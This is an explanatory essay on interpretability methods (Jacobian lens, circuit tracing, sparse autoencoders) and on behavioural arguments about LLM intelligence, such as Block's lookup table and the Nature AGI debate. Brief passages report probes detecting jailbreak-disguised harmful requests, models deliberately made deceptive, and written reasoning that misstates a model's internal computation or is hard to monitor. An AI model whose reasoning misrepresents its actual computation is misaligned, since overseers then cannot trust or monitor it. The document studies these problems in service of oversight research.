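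To look for such a workspace, the researchers developed the Jacobian lens. It measures how much a small change to the activity in a middle layer would affect the scores of words the model might output now or later. This is a slope, like those in gradient descent, but for a number in the model's activity instead of a weight. The slope differs from one text to another. If raising a number by 0.1 raises the score for "France" by 0.3 in one text and 0.1 in another, the slopes are 3 and 1, and their average is 2.

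The researchers average the slopes over 1,000 texts to find words that the activity tends to promote in general, rather than for a reason specific to one text. If *h* is the list of numbers in a middle layer, *J* the table of average slopes and *W* the weights that produce the final scores, the lens calculates

softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

where norm rescales the list. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the researchers read the highest ones. On one prompt, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It only output the numbers, but the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness".

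Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activity that a few of these word patterns can describe. For example, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent, according to Anthropic's summary. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude could still write fluently and recall simple facts, but did worse at complex reasoning. Anthropic described the result more strongly in its summary, writing that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

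In another experiment, the team changed the J-space by training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in uninterrupted conversations, even though the team hadn't trained that behaviour directly. The lens now showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" in those conversations, and removing the new representations undid most of the improvement. This supports the claim that the model uses the same representations to produce reports and to choose what to do.

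If the findings hold up, a model's fluency is poor evidence of its reasoning, because the two depend partly on different representations. The findings also suggest some flexibility, since a model can use the same concept in the J-space for tasks that have little in common, though it may still use the concept incorrectly. The lens covers only part of what happens in the model, because its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers and its basic form identifies only concepts that match a single token.

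In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, comment on the work. Before publication, they exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic, which changed its report partly in response. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. It also stresses that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that.

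### Concepts, states of the world and principles

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that LLMs can have a kind of understanding. They define understanding something as grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding.

The first is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different descriptions of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. The second is understanding the state of the world, in which a model connects concepts into facts, such as Michael Jordan being a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. The third is principled understanding, in which a model replaces many separate facts with a compact rule that connects them, such as the rotation procedure for clock addition.

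A sceptic could reply that any system that compresses text well will contain something that correlates with the Golden Gate Bridge, so finding it doesn't show that the model has a concept. Beckmann and Queloz answer that intervening on the feature changes the output, and that training shaped the feature because distinguishing that bridge from others improved predictions. On some philosophical theories, that is enough for the feature to represent the bridge, and for applying it to anything else to count as a mistake.

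The evidence is strongest for concepts, where it comes from large commercial models and includes interventions. It is mixed for states of the world, since Claude uses the fact that Dallas is in Texas but the taxi models had no coherent map. For principles, the clearest example is a one-layer network that does only one kind of sum, while the LLMs researchers have examined seem to add by a mixture of methods.

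The tiers also describe the kind of mechanism a model has, not how widely or accurately it works. GPT-J appears to add using rotation, which is a principle, but still gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. To judge what a model can do, we need to know whether it has a rule, which problems the rule covers, and how accurately the model follows it.

Beckmann and Queloz are more persuasive when they argue that high and low tiers coexist. A model keeps using memorised phrases and shallow patterns after it has learned something better. In the Dallas example, the shortcut and the two-step path both contributed to the same answer. The useful question is therefore which mechanisms handle a particular task, since it makes little sense to ask whether LLMs as a whole understand or merely imitate.

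### Whether good answers could hide fractured representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) doubt that more training and larger models necessarily lead to better internal representations. They propose that gradient descent tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured when the network stores what should be one piece of information as several separate pieces, and entangled when behaviours that should be independent affect each other.

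A model might learn to add prices in one part of its weights and years in another. It could do both well, but further training that improved its sums with prices wouldn't help with years. If the parts that add prices also affected its spelling, the same training might make its spelling worse. A test of ordinary sums would reveal neither problem. In discussing the hypothesis, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues that such defects are largely invisible on the kind of data the network normally receives, and that two networks that give the same answers on that data can respond differently when someone intervenes.

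Kumar and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and the findings from other studies are mixed. The orbit model looks fractured, since its predictions of force followed a different formula in each group of solar systems. Claude's feature for 6 + 9 does not look fractured, because the model uses it for plain sums, tables of astronomical measurements and the dates of journals. Researchers can check for fractures by changing a fact or rule in one setting and seeing whether the model's answers change in other settings that depend on it. In the *Polymer* experiment, a small example of this, replacing a feature that Lindsey and colleagues had found in an ordinary sum also changed the year in a citation.

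## How complete and reliable are those findings?

The *Polymer* experiment explains one step in how one model completes a citation. A complete account of a model would have to explain most of what it does and let us predict its outputs on new inputs and the effects of changing its parts. For the chess program, "searches three moves deep and counts the pieces" comes close. It applies to every position, and we can use it to predict that the program will give up rooks more readily if someone lowers their value in the code.

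Nobody has an account like this for an LLM, and researchers who trace these models' computations have published figures showing how far they are from one.

### How much researchers can trace

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The examples they published, such as Dallas and the starving rabbit, are successes, and they call them a biased sample. They write that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers also decided for themselves what counted as satisfying, so another team might get a different figure.

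The prompts studied were short. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that it takes a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words, while models that reason in writing produce thousands of words. Each trace explains only one output token. At an hour per token, tracing a 5,000-token answer would take one person more than two years of 40-hour weeks.

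The method depends on how closely the replacement model matches the original. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested a replacement for a small 18-layer LLM and found that its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. The replacement for Claude had three times as many features but was less accurate, with a normalised error of 21.7 per cent in reproducing the layers' outputs, compared with 11.5 per cent for the small model's replacement.

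When researchers study a prompt, they add back whatever the replacement model got wrong, so that its output matches the original model's exactly. This match isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because the same correction would make even a very inaccurate replacement match. The share of influence on the output that comes through features, rather than through the corrections, is more informative because nobody can interpret the corrections. For one example prompt, features accounted for 80 per cent on a measure that gives partial credit and 61 per cent on one that rewards complete explanations.

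The full diagram of a trace can have millions of connections, so researchers cut it down to the most important parts. For a prompt about an acronym, a diagram with 236 parts scored 0.87 on the partial-credit measure, one with 55 parts scored 0.70, and one with 27 parts scored 0.58. An explanation short enough to fit in a paragraph therefore leaves out much of what the method found.

Some of what it leaves out may not matter much. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find the part of a model that best approximates its output on a given input. They found that a small part, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the probabilities of the most likely tokens. This could help researchers decide where to look, but they would still have to work out what that part does.

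### What the traces miss

The traces show what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why. When researchers asked Claude which year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, it answered B. The trace led back to a feature for the correct option, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. According to a later post on Transformer Circuits Thread, this gap makes the traces useless for many prompts.

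Another trace failed because the prompt was unusual. Someone had asked Claude to write malware, scrambling the letters and capitals to disguise the request, and Claude refused. The trace of the scrambled words was almost entirely uninterpretable error, so the researchers couldn't find out what had led to the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues expected the replacement model to do badly on such an atypical prompt. This seriously limits the use of traces for judging intelligence, since unusual inputs are the best test of whether a model has a general procedure.

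The method can also make a general procedure look like several narrow ones. Lindsey and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Replacement models with more features tended to have more specific features. Two features that look separate may therefore belong to the same mechanism, so the researchers treat the amount of generalisation they found as a lower limit.

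Sometimes an inactive feature explains what a model does. Claude has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names such as Michael Jordan switch them off. To explain why Claude answers a question about Jordan, researchers have to notice that the "can't answer" features are off, but the traces normally show only active features. They found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

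### What changing a part can prove

Researchers test their explanations by changing features in the original model, and the results usually agree broadly with the traces. Ameisen and colleagues used the traces to rank how strongly features affect one another, then switched features off to measure the actual effects. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement.

One layer after a change, the effects in the replacement model and the original were reasonably similar, but the differences grew substantially over later layers. The researchers also usually changed several features together and chose the layer where doing so had the greatest effect. Such tests can show that a group of features matters in roughly the expected way, but not that every step in the explanation is right.

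*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) is a well-known warning about experiments of this kind. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip whose design was already known, the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors. They simulated it running three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. In one test, they removed each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study patients with damage to part of the brain.

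Jonas and Kording found that removing some transistors from a chip stopped only one of the games it ran. The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, and a game fails alone when it depends on an operation that the others don't need. A neuroscientist who didn't know the design might wrongly conclude that these were "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording also tried several other standard methods and found plenty of structure in the data, but none of it explained how the chip processes information.

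Some LLM experiments are open to the same objection. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons for one arithmetical rule, for example, accuracy fell most on the problems the rule applied to, but those neurons might do something more general that the problems also require. The Dallas experiment is more convincing because the researchers did more than break the model's answer by removing Texas. They also swapped in California and got the specific new answer their explanation predicted.

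### When two explanations fit the same network

Even a successful experiment may not single out one explanation. The network that controls the staircase lamp had a unit P, which outputs 1 when at least one switch is up, and a unit Q, which outputs 1 only when both are. Suppose training produces a larger network that also has units R and S. R computes *x* − *y* − 0.5, so it outputs 1 when only the first switch is up. S computes *y* − *x* − 0.5, so it outputs 1 when only the second is. The last unit turns the lamp on if P − Q + R + S − 0.5 is above zero.

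Alice deletes R and S, finds that the lamp still works, and concludes that the network checks for "at least one switch up, but not both". Bob deletes P and Q instead, finds that the lamp still works, and concludes that the network checks for "only the first or only the second". Each has found a circuit that matches the whole network for all four combinations of switch positions.

But their explanations make different predictions if both switches get stuck halfway, so that *x* and *y* are 0.5. P then outputs 1 and the other three units output 0, so Alice predicts that the lamp will be on and Bob predicts that it will be off. The whole network turns it on, as Alice predicted. Nobody could have known from the ordinary switch positions that Bob's explanation would fail.

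Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the evidence can single it out. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether explanations in mechanistic interpretability are identifiable. They trained networks on simple logical functions like the one for the lamp, and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their first strategy was to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret it. Their second was to start with a possible algorithm and look for activity that matches it.

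Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several possible interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network's activity, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

This may not matter if the goal is only to predict and control a network, because any explanation that reliably allows both is good enough. It matters more for judging whether the network has a general procedure, because explanations that match on familiar inputs can differ on new ones. An LLM has vastly more possible circuits than these networks, too many for anyone to check, but researchers can still narrow them down by finding inputs on which they give different results, as with the halfway switches.

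The competing accounts of addition in LLMs may be a milder case of this. Ameisen and colleagues found features that match the rules of thumb in one account, and they think these features are also roughly consistent with the circles in the other. But some important features, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, don't fit the circles. The researchers also say that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

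### Whether sparse autoencoders find the right features

All this assumes that the features are real. Sparse autoencoders, the networks that separate a model's activity into features, became popular partly because the features seemed to correspond to human concepts. But nobody has a list of an LLM's true features to check them against.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests from users. To make the task harder, they disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contained. Some of the jailbreaks appeared only in the final test.

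The rival method was a much simpler one called a linear probe. It multiplies each number in one layer's activity by a weight and adds up the results, much like the logistic regression that predicted the student's exam result. The team trained it on about 4,000 labelled examples, using activity from Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion weights. They scored each method by how often it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored at least 0.999, even when harmful requests were disguised in unfamiliar ways.

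A probe that used a single feature from the sparse autoencoder couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, the probe fitted them and did well on similar requests, but on unfamiliar ones it did distinctly worse than a probe that could use every number. The team had expected the opposite. They thought a probe limited to a few meaningful features would carry over better to new cases, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

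The researchers also trained a linear probe on the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, to see what the reconstruction had lost. The score fell by 0.002 on requests like those in training. It fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar requests, so the probe would rank about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, instead of at most one in 1,000. Training the autoencoder further on conversations reduced that second drop to 0.039.

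These results come from one task, and the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on many data sets and found much the same. According to Smith's team, sparse autoencoders rarely did better in that study, and when they did it was mainly because many labels were wrong and possibly because there was little data. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong simple method to compare with, and that they had wanted sparse autoencoders to do better.

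After this, the DeepMind team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. They turned to comparing versions of a model, studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason in writing. They suspect that the field has invested too much in sparse autoencoders, and they are also pessimistic about transcoders, the related technique behind Anthropic's traces.

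*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data made from features the researchers had chosen, because no true list of an LLM's features exists. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of the chosen features. This shows that a sparse autoencoder can miss most of the features known to be in its data. The figure may not apply to LLMs, because their real activity may have a different structure.

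People who still use these methods argue, with good reason, that a linear probe can find only what someone has already thought to look for, because its user must supply a concept and labelled examples of it. Anthropic's researchers set out to show that Claude didn't plan its rhymes and discovered that it did. The DeepMind team made a smaller unexpected discovery. Their sparse autoencoder had a feature for question marks that separated harmless requests from harmful ones suspiciously well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before training the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect question marks.

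*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also lists earlier successes, including removing bias from a classifier and finding undesirable features in a model of people's preferences. It notes that each study looked at a single example and that some made weaker comparisons than others. Smith and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders are useful for exploration, but say it is very hard to tell which flaws are fundamental and which someone will fix.

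### What researchers expect

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he would bet strongly on researchers having something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He also gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. He worried that very powerful AI might arrive before such a scan exists.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, disagrees. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay he co-wrote for AI Frontiers, argues that years of work on mechanisms have produced little of practical value, and that researchers should study patterns across a whole model instead of starting with its smallest parts.

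These views conflict less if we separate detecting a problem in a model from explaining how the model works. The linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, but it doesn't show how Gemma recognises them. Amodei could therefore get his scan even if Hendrycks is right that nobody will ever fully explain the mechanisms. But a scan that reliably detected deception wouldn't necessarily help us find out whether a model has a general method for algebra.

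*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reviews what remains unsolved in the field. Its authors include members of Anthropic's tracing team and of the DeepMind group that moved away from sparse autoencoders, so researchers who chose different methods can agree on what is missing. Beckmann and Queloz call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has many interesting results but little agreement on its basic concepts and methods. Lindsey and colleagues use the same word, and describe their own method as a stepping stone that they will probably replace with something significantly different.

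### Models that outsiders can't open

Most researchers can't do these experiments on the most capable models. To change a feature, they need access to the model's internal activity, and companies that keep their weights private usually let outsiders see only the outputs. Anthropic published its method and some of its code, so others can apply the method to open models. But an outside team can't repeat the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku without Anthropic's help. A mechanism found in that model may not exist in later ones.

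Outsiders can sometimes read a model's written reasoning instead, but that reasoning may not match what happens inside the model. When researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, its written reasoning described a calculation, but they could find no trace of it inside the model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

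### One behaviour or a whole model

Researchers with access to a model can sometimes show that a particular mechanism contributes to a chosen behaviour, as they did in the Dallas experiment without a complete account of how Claude works. This doesn't establish how far the mechanism extends, but they can investigate that by repeating the experiment with other wordings.

Nobody can list the procedures in a whole model's weights or say what share of its answers come from general ones. Showing that a model lacks a procedure is also much harder than showing that it has one. Lindsey and colleagues say that if they searched a model for dangerous reasoning and found none, they would become only slightly more confident that it was safe, because they could easily have missed such reasoning. A failed search for a general method of addition is likewise weak evidence that the model lacks one.

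## Can intelligence be judged from behaviour alone?

Nobody can list the procedures in an LLM's weights or in a human brain. We still judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and some scientists and philosophers think we should judge LLMs the same way. If they are right, we can find out whether a model is intelligent without knowing how it works.

### From Turing's test to today's models

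The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test based on behaviour alone in 1950. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a version in which a judge spends perhaps an hour exchanging typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Turing wanted to ask whether a machine could pass instead of asking whether machines can think. He treated a pass as enough to show thinking but not as necessary for it, because he accepted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it failed.

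Rapaport (2026), a computer scientist and philosopher, still defends Turing's approach. He argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take an LLM to be intelligent. Some models have done well by that standard. In an article for the University of California, Johnson reports a 2025 experiment in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they correctly identified the real people.

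In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues make a broader argument from behaviour and conclude that current LLMs already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They define general intelligence as strong performance in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either.

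Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. If a student solves 20 unfamiliar equations, a teacher concludes that the student knows algebra, because luck would be a much worse explanation. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes them as saying that we don't "peer inside their heads" to check that other people understand things. We infer it from conversation and problem-solving, and no single test is conclusive.

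According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, the Turing test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that leading LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and that the third requires more than we expect of people, since hardly anyone makes such discoveries.

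### Whether statistics can be intelligent

The evidence for the *Nature* argument includes success on new problems. Vannacci's *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, an essay critical of the argument, lists new mathematical problems, professional exams, working computer code and the transfer of skills between distant fields. Success on new problems counts against the common objection that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text and must therefore fail on problems that are really new.

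Chen and colleagues also deny that relying on statistics sets LLMs apart. They claim that all intelligence has to extract structure from correlational data, and the blog post *To what extent is it true that "All intelligence, human or artificial…"?* takes its title from this claim. The claim is a good answer to the objection that "it's only statistics" rules out intelligence, but it doesn't show what structure a particular model has extracted. That structure may be closer to Kepler's ellipses, which describe how the planets move, than to Newton's law of gravitation, which explains why they move that way.

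Some critics say that LLMs can only interpolate, or fill in gaps between known cases, and can't extrapolate beyond them. The distinction is clear when each case is a single number. If a model has trained on the weights of children aged 3 to 7, estimating the weight of a 5-year-old is interpolation and estimating that of a 10-year-old is extrapolation. In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one commenter points out that the distinction stops being useful when each case consists of many numbers. Suppose a new case has 1,000 numbers, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of falling within the range of the training data. The chance that they all do is about 1 in 23,000, so almost every new case counts as extrapolation. The commenter thinks it is more useful to ask whether a model follows an identifiable algorithm, and to test this by intervening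 inside the model.

Chen and colleagues take a behavioural view of world models too. Daily Nous readers quote them as saying that having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. We can test this ability without looking inside the model, but the result depends on which circumstances we try. The model trained on the shortest taxi routes, for example, did well on ordinary journeys but usually failed when researchers added detours.

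None of this requires claiming to know how LLMs work. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building them.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Block set out to show that no amount of sensible conversation is enough for intelligence. He first repaired a weakness in Turing's test, that judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Rapaport's view has the same problem, since people can take a very simple program to be intelligent.

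Block therefore considered a proposed definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on a judge. Under this definition, intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. He then imagined a machine that has this capacity but isn't intelligent.

The machine's programmers start with every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. They keep only the strings that read as a conversation in which every second sentence is a sensible reply, perhaps one that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the user types sentence A, the machine picks a random string that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the user types C, the machine does the same with the strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on for an hour.

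The machine is a lookup table, and Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of the pun and stored it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant, until we learn that he is using each grandmaster's moves against the other.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He claims only that some processing, such as looking up stored strings, is too simple to count as intelligent. He doesn't think intelligence requires a humanlike mechanism. If we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology worked differently.

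In reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner processes, reveals that it isn't intelligent. For example, a table written last year contains nothing about this morning's news. But Block had anticipated this example. An intelligent person who has spent 25 years on a desert island doesn't know the news either, and the programmers could choose to imitate such a person.

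*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) proposes rules for making the argument fair. One is that the table mustn't come from conscious beings who act out a response to every possible input. If it did, someone would have thought about each reply, which might be why the replies seem intelligent. Block's argument can still work under this rule, because he says the same table would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by a cosmic accident.

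### How big the table would have to be

Suppose a table must cover every exchange of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, and there are 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Each position in the exchange can hold any of the 50,000, so the number of possible exchanges is

50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Even if each atom could store one entry, the table would fill 10^390 universes.

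Most of these exchanges are gibberish, and a sensible designer would leave them out. Chinchilla's compression of Wikipedia gives a rough idea of how many would remain. It needed about 2.7 bits per token, which is equivalent to choosing among 6.5 equally likely tokens. At that rate there are 6.5^100, or about 10^81, plausible passages of 100 tokens, which is still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 200 tokens there are more than 10^160.

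Block made a similar estimate. He assumed 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and a conversation of 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 strings. He also suggested ways to save space. One is to use Basic English, which has only 850 words, but 75 of them can still form about 10^220 strings. Another is to store one reply to each thing the user might type, instead of every sensible conversation. If the user types half of the 100 tokens, that still leaves 50,000^50, or about 10^235, possible inputs.

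Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, used physics to calculate how long a conversation a memorizing machine could sustain. He considered how much information a region of space and time can hold and how long it takes to move that information, since the machine must find its reply before the user gives up waiting. In a later blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he gives the answer as a few seconds at most, which he says is "no Turing Test at all".

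### Why Block and Shieber can both be right

Block doesn't need the machine to be physically possible, because he is attacking a definition. He points out that if someone defined life in a way that made paper clips alive, we could reject the definition without having a better one. Likewise, if "intelligent" meant "able to reply sensibly", the machine would be intelligent in any universe big enough to hold it. Anyone who finds that absurd should reject the definition, even if our universe is too small for the machine.

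But Chen and colleagues' argument depends on evidence, not on this definition. A line of footprints on a beach is excellent evidence that someone walked there, even though we can imagine a universe in which footprints often form by chance. Similarly, a long and sensible conversation is excellent evidence that we aren't dealing with Block's table, because no such table could exist.

Shieber's result also strengthens a reply that the philosopher Daniel Dennett made to Block. Dennett suggested adding to the definition that an intelligent system must give sensible replies without an explosive growth in the resources it needs. Block answered that adding this condition concedes his point, because it concerns what happens inside the machine. But if Shieber is right, we can infer from the length of the conversation that a machine meets the condition, without looking inside it.

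An LLM is far too small to be Block's table, but it could still depend on many stored fragments and shallow rules. Block thought that a small table combined with tricks like Weizenbaum's might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread questions. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* would exclude this version, because it also requires the table to be complete and not rely on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". That is reasonable in an argument about an imaginary machine, because we can't tell whether unspecified tricks would amount to intelligence. But researchers who examined how LLMs add seem to have found just such a mixture of storage and rules.

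The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, thinks the size of the table doesn't matter. Once we know that an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, he argues, how big it has to be is an open question, and LLMs prove that it can be much smaller than the universe. But LLMs prove this only if we already know that they are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

Another of Block's imaginary machines is closer to an LLM, which is first trained to predict what people write. The machine uses a theory of your psychology and a description of your present state to work out how you would reply to any question, so it needs no enormous table. Block suggests that it simulates your thinking without doing any thinking itself, although he admits that he only sketches an argument for this.

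However, Block doesn't think that all machines of this type are unintelligent. He says a machine's intelligence depends on whether the causes and effects among its internal states mirror those among our mental states. Behaviour alone can't show whether they do. Lindsey and colleagues tested a small part of these causal relations in Claude when they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California.

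### Whether the training objective explains everything

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter published in *Nature* in April 2026, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as equal black boxes that we have to judge by their outputs. He rejects this symmetry. Human intelligence is a natural phenomenon, and our concept of intelligence comes from it. We don't fully understand what produces it, so when we call a person intelligent, we have no rival explanation of their behaviour. But engineers designed LLMs and know that they work by "statistical optimization of token prediction". Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what LLMs do, which leaves nothing for intelligence to explain.

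He is right that the two cases differ, but his explanation isn't sufficient. It is an example of Millière and Buckner's Re-description Fallacy, because it fits a model that has memorised sums and one that can add equally well. A biologist could similarly say that natural selection shaped human brains to help people survive and reproduce. That is true, but it doesn't rule out the explanation that a particular student solved an equation because they knew algebra.

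Vannacci would accept that a machine had general intelligence if there were evidence that its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. This standard is strange because a physical system's mechanism, if known in enough detail, always accounts for what the system does. By this test, no machine could count as intelligent once people understood it completely, and people might fail too if neuroscience ever fully explained the brain. It would make more sense to ask whether the mechanism, once we find it, is of a kind that should be called intelligent.

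*A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that people who dismiss LLMs as "just next-token predictors" need to justify the claim further, especially as LLMs are arguably the most predictive models of human cognition available. But as Block's simulation shows, a system can predict how people behave without working the way they do.

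### Objections to how a system works

In their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish prescriptive from empirical criticisms of AI. A prescriptive criticism holds that a system must be built a certain way to count as AGI, however well it does on a test. An empirical criticism holds that a certain way of building AI won't work. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject prescriptive criticisms because they think passing the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, we should improve the test. They welcome empirical criticisms, but say a system refutes them by passing a well-constructed test.

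Block's objection restricts how an intelligent machine can be built, but it rules out only machines that find their answers in a lookup table. Improving the test wouldn't answer the objection, because the imaginary programmers could write a longer table for any test of fixed length. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's advice to improve the test therefore fails as a way to define intelligence. It works much better for machines that people could actually build, since a longer test would defeat those that rely on lookup.

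Many doubts about LLMs are of neither type. Someone who suspects that a model has memorised the answers to an exam is questioning what the result is evidence for, and needn't think that AGI requires a particular design or that LLMs will never achieve it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig partly share this doubt. They write that developers often tune models narrowly to exam questions, so a model that passes a medical exam isn't qualified to be a doctor.

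One way to rule out memorised answers is to ask novel questions. But we can't tell from a model's answer whether the question was novel. For that we need to know what was in the training data and which changes to a question make it new for the model. Replacing the names in a familiar puzzle makes little difference to a model that treats names as variables, but a model that has stored the puzzle word for word may fail. Designing a good behavioural test therefore requires some idea of what might be happening inside the model.

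### What else we know about people

We don't judge a neighbour's intelligence from behaviour alone, even though we never inspect the neighbour's brain. On Daily Nous, Maudlin argues that we first understand intelligence from our own case, then attribute it to others when we have reason to believe that they are doing something similar. A large part of that reason is knowing that an answer came from a human brain and not from a phone hidden under the desk. He compares this to buying fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not in a town where many people make convincing fakes.

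Behaviour is better evidence of intelligence in people than in LLMs, partly because people have limited memories and learn from far less text. A student who solves an unusual geometry problem after seeing only 50 is unlikely to have remembered the solution. The same solution from an LLM is weaker evidence of a general method, because its training text may have contained hundreds of similar problems.

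We also know from long experience which human abilities go together. Someone who can prove a difficult theorem can nearly always count the people in a room. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, even within a single field. If so, we can't infer a model's easier abilities from its harder ones, as we would with a person, and have to test them separately.

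Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, give examples of similar behaviour with different causes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when they hadn't seen the photographs before. This doesn't mean they could reason about people. More recently, researchers asked people and LLMs to judge how reliable news sources were. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models tended to remain confident.

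Each additional kind of behavioural test rules out some of the processes that could have produced the earlier results, as the detours did for the taxi model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that behavioural similarity on its own provides "no insight" into whether the underlying processes support general intelligence. The researchers looked at more of the people's and models' behaviour, including how confident they were, and that was how they noticed that the two differed.

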